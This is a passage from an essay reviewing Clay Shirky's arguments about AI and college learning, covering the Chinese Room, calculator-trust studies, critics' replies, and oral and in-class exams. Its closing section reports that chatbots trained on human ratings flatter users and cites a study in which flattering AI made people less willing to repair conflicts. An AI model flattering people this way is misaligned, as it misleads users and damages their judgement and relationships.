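This protects Shirky from the best-known objection to Searle, the systems reply, which holds that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols meant "hamburger". Philosophers still argue about this, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, people who make the systems reply concede that the man himself does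 not understand. That concession is enough for Shirky, because the college is trying to teach the student, even if the student and ChatGPT together understand *Hamlet*.

Some critics think the man in the Chinese Room might understand Chinese after all, or that people's intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable. Shirky's example doesn't depend on intuition, because William's reading was tested. In January 2023, he scored below the first percentile in basic reading skills, as he had three years earlier.

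The systems reply does suggest a harder question for Shirky, which is why a school should test the student alone. Adults work with software, and a phone can read a letter aloud. The student who asked why he shouldn't use a car to get to point B could say that he and the car should get the grade together. For someone with a severe reading disability, this argument has some force, and read-aloud software may be useful to William all his life. But he could learn to read, and some institutions do test people alone. He had hoped to join the army, whose entrance exam requires a score of at least 31 and allows no accommodations for enlistment. He scored 7. (His diagnoses would have barred him in any case.)

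The comparison is also off in its details. Searle's man works hard, looking up every character himself, without coming to understand Chinese. Shirky's complaint is about students who avoid the effort that leads to understanding. A student who pastes in a prompt is more like the people outside the room, who pass in questions and collect the answers.

William doesn't quite fit either, because he understood spoken English. The Tennessee Department of State's order includes a step that Kethledge and Shirky leave out. After using Grammarly, William had software read the paper aloud to him, and he changed whatever he disliked or thought "didn't sound right". He couldn't read the paper, but he could follow it by ear and may have learned something about George Washington. He was closest to Searle's man when he clicked through Grammarly's corrections without understanding them. Most of Shirky's NYU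 students have the opposite problem, since they can read a paper they haven't thought through.

The comparison works best for the people outside the room. They see good answers and assume that whoever sent them understands Chinese, much as a teacher might assume that a student who hands in a good paper understands the subject. The Chinese Room makes Shirky's point about grading vivid, but a thought experiment can't show how often teachers make this mistake.

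### The calculator

Shirky does cite research for his other comparison, to the calculator, and it suggests that students use calculators to avoid having to understand a problem. He also says that teachers still ban them while children are learning arithmetic. Both points are his reply to the common claim that teachers worried about calculators for no good reason.

The most striking study he mentions is an experiment. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave college students an onscreen calculator that they had programmed to show wrong answers to certain problems, and watched for signs of suspicion. The research involved 482 undergraduates, according to Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors*. When the calculator indicated that a woman born in 1942 was 60 in 1994, instead of 52, only 21 percent showed suspicion. The researchers then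 made the errors much larger, so that a woman born in 1945 came out as 114, and 47 percent still showed none. Shirky puts this at four in 10 who "simply accepted" the answer, so he slightly understates the figure, though some of those students may have had doubts that they kept to themselves. (The birth year may itself be a slip. The researchers were inflating the correct answers by 120 percent, which turns 52 into 114 but turns 49 into 108.)

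In another version, students who were rewarded for doing well were more accurate overall but no more suspicious of the calculator. Students who were better at mathematics were more likely to notice errors. Double Helix's *Do you trust your calculator too much* adds that errors were easier to spot in real-world questions than in bare equations, presumably because people have a rough idea of facts such as how long humans live.

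This is good evidence that people often fail to check a machine's answers. Shirky uses it to support the claim that calculators had damaged their number sense, but it isn't evidence of that, because researchers would need to compare students who had learned arithmetic with and without calculators. The finding about stronger students does suggest a reason to teach arithmetic first, since people need some skill of their own to notice when a machine is wrong.

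Shirky's other piece of evidence is closer to the question but weaker. He says that Johns Hopkins students who had used calculators heavily before college got worse grades in college mathematics. This correlation doesn't show that calculators caused the worse grades. Children who struggled with mathematics may have relied on calculators more, or some schools may have combined heavy calculator use with poor teaching.

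He has a stronger argument when he objects to studies that count higher test scores as a benefit of calculators. He compares this to giving someone a car and concluding that they can run faster. The comparison applies only if the students had calculators during the test. In that case the scores can be badly misleading, as the practice scores were in the Turkish trial of GPT-4.

Comparing AI to a calculator understates both the danger and the benefit of AI. Someone using a calculator to find the woman's age still has to realize that the problem calls for subtraction. A chatbot can choose the method and write out the answer, leaving the student with nothing to do. It also makes mistakes without anyone rigging it, and a false claim in an essay about the Great Leap Forward is harder to notice than a calculator's answer that the woman is 114. But a chatbot can also explain why subtraction is the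 right method and make up another practice problem, which an ordinary calculator can't do.

Calculators are also much easier to control than ChatGPT. A third-grade teacher can collect them before an arithmetic lesson and hand them back afterward, but a professor who assigns a take-home essay can't do the same with ChatGPT.

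## How readers responded and what Shirky proposed next

The published replies to Shirky's essay came from a handful of scholars and bloggers, so they can't show what teachers in general thought of it. David Labaree, a historian of education at Stanford, reposted the essay on his blog and drew two points from it: that students are using AI in ways that harm their learning, and that it's "really hard to convince them to stop doing it." These differ slightly from Shirky's two problems, because Shirky also wanted to know how to encourage good uses. In *sadness*, a post on the blog ayjay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs quoted the passage about teachers' distress, called "sadness" the correct term, and said students feel it too.

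The literacy historian Harvey Graff and the writing scholar Sean Kamperman were less impressed. Their *Contradictions without Dialectics* (2025) listed Shirky's title among several that treat AI as a single thing, either good or bad. They thought writers should ask how people use AI, which programs they use, and to what ends. Shirky spends much of the essay on how people use AI, so the criticism fits his title better than his argument. It is fairer about programs, because he rarely distinguishes one from another, although the difference mattered a great deal in the Turkish trial he cites.

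Timothy Taylor, an economist and career editor, engaged more closely with the argument on his blog, Conversable Economist, in August 2025. He agreed that AI poses a real challenge, since it can produce work that would once have earned a passing grade. But he drew a different lesson from William A.'s case. He considered William's ability to work with dictation software, ChatGPT and Grammarly valuable in a modern economy. He knew young people at consulting firms who turned interviews into clean transcripts with a list of the main points at the top. Taylor wrote that the true complaint in William's case was that the education system "lied about what he had actually learned."

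Taylor is right that William's grades were misleading, but his example of the consultant weakens his argument. A consultant has to read the transcript to check that the list of main points is accurate, and William couldn't read it. The school system would still have lost in court if his grades had been honest, because it lost for failing to plan how to teach him to read.

### Judging a draft and writing one

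Taylor also compared learning to write with learning arithmetic. Children learn to calculate by hand even though they will use calculators later, and he hopes they keep some sense of when an answer must be wrong. For writing, he similarly wants teachers to put less weight on "authorship", the ability to produce an acceptable draft from a blank screen, and more on "editorship", the ability to question a draft and improve it.

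People who have never learned to write a draft can judge one to some extent, but it's unclear how well. Many readers who couldn't write a novel can tell when one is dull, and William listened to his AI-written papers and changed whatever sounded wrong. An editor also has to notice what is missing, though, and a missing argument doesn't sound wrong. Students who have had to explain why the Great Leap Forward failed are more likely to notice when a fluent draft doesn't explain it. The experiment with the calculator that gave wrong answers also supports this.

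Taylor doesn't really dispute this, because he would still teach and test the basics without AI. He and Shirky disagree mainly about how much of writing is basic. Taylor is thinking of the five-paragraph essay, a form that students can learn and then leave to a machine. Shirky assigns papers to make students think about *Hamlet*, which they are still learning to do after ninth grade.

Students can also have AI do the editing. According to Academica's *To combat AI, higher ed can draw on an older, more relational model*, Shirky later listed asking students to critique AI output among the strategies that had failed. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* (2026), two people disagreed about one such assignment, in which a Yale professor had students generate labels for ceramics in the university's gallery and then criticize them. Oscar Taube, a pediatrician, planned to adapt the idea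 for doctors in training. Susanna Schantz thought students would learn more by writing their own labels and comparing them. The exercise probably suits Taube's trainees better, since they have medical knowledge and methods for checking its output.

### In-class essays, oral exams and office hours

In April, Shirky had written that universities didn't know how to persuade students to avoid harmful uses of AI. By August 26, 2025, when the New York Times published his op-ed *Students Hate Them. Universities Need Them*, he had largely given up on persuasion. *Colleges should go 'medieval' on students to beat AI cheating* (Ma, 2025) reports his new position that colleges need ways "to require the work necessary for learning". He proposed moving from take-home assignments to in-class essays in blue books (booklets for handwritten exams in American colleges), oral examinations and required office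 hours. This brought him closer to the Carnegie Mellon handbook's advice to influence what students do.

Shirky presented the change as a return to older practices. Books were scarce in medieval universities, so students listened to teachers read aloud and took oral examinations. Written work became important in Europe only centuries later, and in American schools in the late 19th century. Universities once managed without take-home essays, but this history doesn't show that they could do so in lecture courses with hundreds of students.

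Teachers can again use essays to judge what students understand if the essays are written in class, because students without a device have to remember the material and organize an argument themselves. This depends on supervision, and Shirky thought classrooms might have to be free of devices, because some students had used chatbots even to answer questions in class. Hendrick reports in *The Death of the University Degree* that Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to require proctors at all in-person exams, after 133 years of trusting students to take them unsupervised.

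In-class essays take fairly little staff time, apart from reading the handwriting, because one proctor can watch a large room. Their larger drawback is that they can't assess work that takes longer than a class period, such as spending three weeks in an archive or setting a draft aside and returning to it with a better idea. Shirky conceded that timed tests may favor students who think quickly over those who think deeply.

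Oral exams check understanding more directly, because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) describes a biomedical engineering class at Cornell in which students submit written problem sets and then defend them for 20 minutes. Professor Chris Schaffer and his teaching assistants grade only the defense. Schaffer wants students to do the work, or at least to understand it well enough to explain it. A student could therefore get a solution from ChatGPT, study it until it made sense, and do well. Shirky shouldn't object to this, since the student has put in effort and learned something.

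Schaffer has 70 students, so one round of defenses takes more than 23 hours, and there are several rounds each semester. His assistants save some of that time because they no longer grade the written work. In another Cornell engineering course, the professor gives each of 180 students a four-minute mock interview. The interviews take 12 hours but leave time for only a few questions each. David O'Connor, who has taught at an elite university for 40 years, commented below Shirky's *I, chatbot* that he now assigns papers only when he can have students defend them in an oral exam. He added that "the numbers defeat this mode of teaching very quickly."

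An oral exam also doesn't test how well a student writes, and a nervous student may know more than they manage to say. Carolyn Aslan, who trains Cornell's instructors in oral assessment, suggests explaining the format beforehand and starting with easy questions. Some of Schaffer's students told Gecker that they were nervous at first but came to prefer the oral format.

Required office hours have the weakest connection to the grade. A teacher who asks about a draft can find out whether the student understands it and send them back to work before the paper is due. But if only the paper counts, the student can still have AI write the final version. Meeting with 100 students for ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, and students with jobs would have to find the time too. By March 2026, Shirky was telling Gecker that NYU instructors wanted to look students in the eye and ask whether they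 knew the material. More of them were requiring office hours, assigning presentations and calling on students without warning, though Gecker doesn't say how many.

### The case against blue books

Steven Krause, who teaches writing, found it odd that Shirky, famous for his enthusiasm about new media, was recommending blue books. In *Enough With the Blue-books Already!*, Krause (2025) pointed out that in-person assessment can't work in online courses, and that about a quarter of college students take all their courses online. He also thought timed writing was bad teaching because students get no feedback from classmates and no chance to revise.

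Krause prefers classes of no more than 25, though he admits colleges couldn't do this for every course. He sees drafts and version histories in his own classes. When he suspects a student has pasted in AI text, he talks to them and lets them redo the work, and he says almost all of them pass. NYU had recommended much the same approach, with disappointing results. Krause may do better because he knows his students' writing, but he concedes that some have probably fooled him, and he can't know how many.

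The economist Joshua Gans, who teaches in a business school, also replied to the August op-ed rather than the Chronicle essay. In *Blue books are a bad idea*, he used Shirky's own definition of learning, a change in long-term memory, against him. Gans remembered cramming for exams over a couple of weeks and then forgetting the material. He added that exam pressure had driven some students out of education, and that professors hadn't noticed because they had done well under it.

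He also objected to the cost of supervised exams. If assessment is meant to get students to study more than they otherwise would, colleges should want a lot of it, and supervision makes each assessment more expensive. Gans would use AI to test students continually and let them try again until they know the material. He once let his own students revise assignments for a better grade, and he now regrets dropping the policy after those who had done well the first time complained.

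Cramming results more from having a few big exams than from writing in class. Recalling material is a desirable difficulty, so a short in-class essay every week might help students remember it. But weekly essays would require more class time and grading, so Gans's objection about cost would apply again. Bell partly defends blue books in *Beating AI in the Classroom*, though not in reply to Gans. He would keep term papers and take-home exams but shift weight from them to work that students do without AI. He accepts that students' writing will suffer if they do fewer long assignments, but thinks they may speak better.

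Under Gans's plan, students could use AI to pass the AI's tests. He suggests making this just inconvenient enough not to be worth it, and admits that the idea may be "fantasy". The German laboratory experiments slightly support him, since students asked ChatGPT for fewer solutions when they couldn't copy and paste. But those students were practicing, and they would have more reason to put up with the inconvenience if they were being graded.

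Panos Ipeirotis, an NYU business professor, has tried part of what Gans wants. In his course on AI product management, students took the final exam from home by talking to an AI agent with a cloned human voice. It questioned them about their group project, followed up on their answers, and gave hints when they got stuck. Ipeirotis then graded the exams with AI's help. He wants to pair an oral exam with every written assignment, and this format solves the scheduling problem that makes oral exams hard to run. Students' reactions were mixed, and one told Gecker that the agent paused oddly and asked several questions at once. A student at home could also have a second AI supply the answers, unless someone is watching.

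Gans raises the more basic question of why professors should push adults who are paying for their own education to study more than they want to. One answer is that students may study less than they would like to when nobody checks. The NYU senior on Reddit, for example, hated relying on ChatGPT but did so anyway.

### Modest changes or large ones

Jonathan Rees, a historian at Colorado State University–Pueblo, thinks professors can handle AI without blue books or much else that is new. In *The AI Nuisance*, which the American Association of University Professors published in its magazine in spring 2026, he compares AI with online courses, smartphones and MOOCs, all of which were supposed to transform higher education. Rees was criticizing a 2025 Chronicle forum, *How AI Is Changing Higher Education*, rather than responding to Shirky. The forum's contributors included Zeynep Tufekci, Ian Bogost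 and Yascha Mounk.

Rees bans AI, but he has made only small changes to his assignments. Students must use particular terms from his lectures, underline their thesis, and take their sources from a particular database or website. He won't go back to pencil and paper, because he thinks it would force him to overemphasize memorization and make his students' writing worse. He grades the essays he receives without trying to prove who wrote them, and has adopted a visiting speaker's advice that work that once earned a C should now get an F.

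Rees's grading works only while AI writes badly. He says that AI-written essays have no thesis to underline and can't sustain an argument, but that is no longer true of the best models. A student can also paste the required terms into the prompt. His grading also gives up on what Shirky cares about most, because if an essay gets the same grade no matter who wrote it, the grade measures only output. Under the stricter standard, a student whose honest effort used to earn a C could fail, while a classmate with a good chatbot gets a B.

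MIT's president took the opposite view of how much AI matters. In *AI and education*, Kornbluth (2026) called AI a "watershed" for higher education when she released a report by a committee of faculty, students and staff. The committee concluded that AI could produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum (MIT, 2026). It thought problem sets, take-home exams and long papers had lost value for both teaching and assessment.

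The committee agreed with Shirky about the problem but was warier of in-class exams. Many MIT instructors had already given exams more weight. The committee warned that this leaves students with less reason to struggle through long problem sets, which is how they learn to do hard problems. It preferred oral exams, portfolios of a semester's work, and take-home assignments followed by a conversation in class. It acknowledged that these would need more teaching assistants and rooms, and perhaps limits on class size. MIT can afford this more easily than most colleges.

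The committee also still believed in persuasion, urging instructors to explain why they forbid or allow AI and saying that students need to believe doing the work themselves is in their own interest. NYU had tried that, and according to Shirky its students already understood the reasons. But the committee also considered the pressures on students, who had told it they were most tempted to use AI when they feared missing a deadline. As a thought experiment, its members discussed abolishing grades, which would remove much of the incentive to cheat. Shirky's remedies make it harder for students to substitute AI for their own work, but don't make them any less anxious about their grades.

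### Flattery and difficult conversations

Oral exams require unscripted conversation, which Shirky now thinks many students use AI to avoid. In *Students Are Skipping the Hardest Part of Growing Up*, published in the New York Times in February 2026, he recalls a friend's class in 2023 in which students typed the professor's questions into ChatGPT and read its answers aloud. At the time he thought they were avoiding the effort of thinking. He now suspects they were avoiding the stress of an unscripted conversation. He calls this avoidance "emotional offloading", and it worries him more than students having AI write their history papers.

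His examples include University of Illinois students who cheated in a course and then used AI to write their apologies. RNZ added breakup texts to the list in a radio interview the following month. But at a panel Shirky attended, high school students mostly described using AI to prepare. One had used it to rehearse a difficult talk with a friend because she didn't want to sound rude. That seems closer to what Shirky would call engaged use in a classroom, since she still had to have the conversation herself.

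He also worries about flattery. In *I, chatbot*, he explains that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer confident, flattering answers to merely accurate ones. He cites a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which people who talked to a flattering AI became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. The study is good evidence that flattery can affect how people handle a particular quarrel, but it doesn't show that years of flattery leave young people worse at getting along with others. Shirky says only that this may happen.

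Shirky doesn't expect individuals to solve the problem by giving up AI, which he compares to boasting about not owning a television. He points instead to smartphones, which people treated as a matter of willpower for almost two decades before schools began banning them from classrooms and governments tried age limits on social media. At that pace, he warns, a collective response to AI's effect on relationships would begin in the late 2030s. He suggests more live conversation in offices and on dating sites, and imagines notaries certifying that prospective roommates can communicate without AI. But nobody can set rules for how friends talk to each other the way a professor can require an oral exam.
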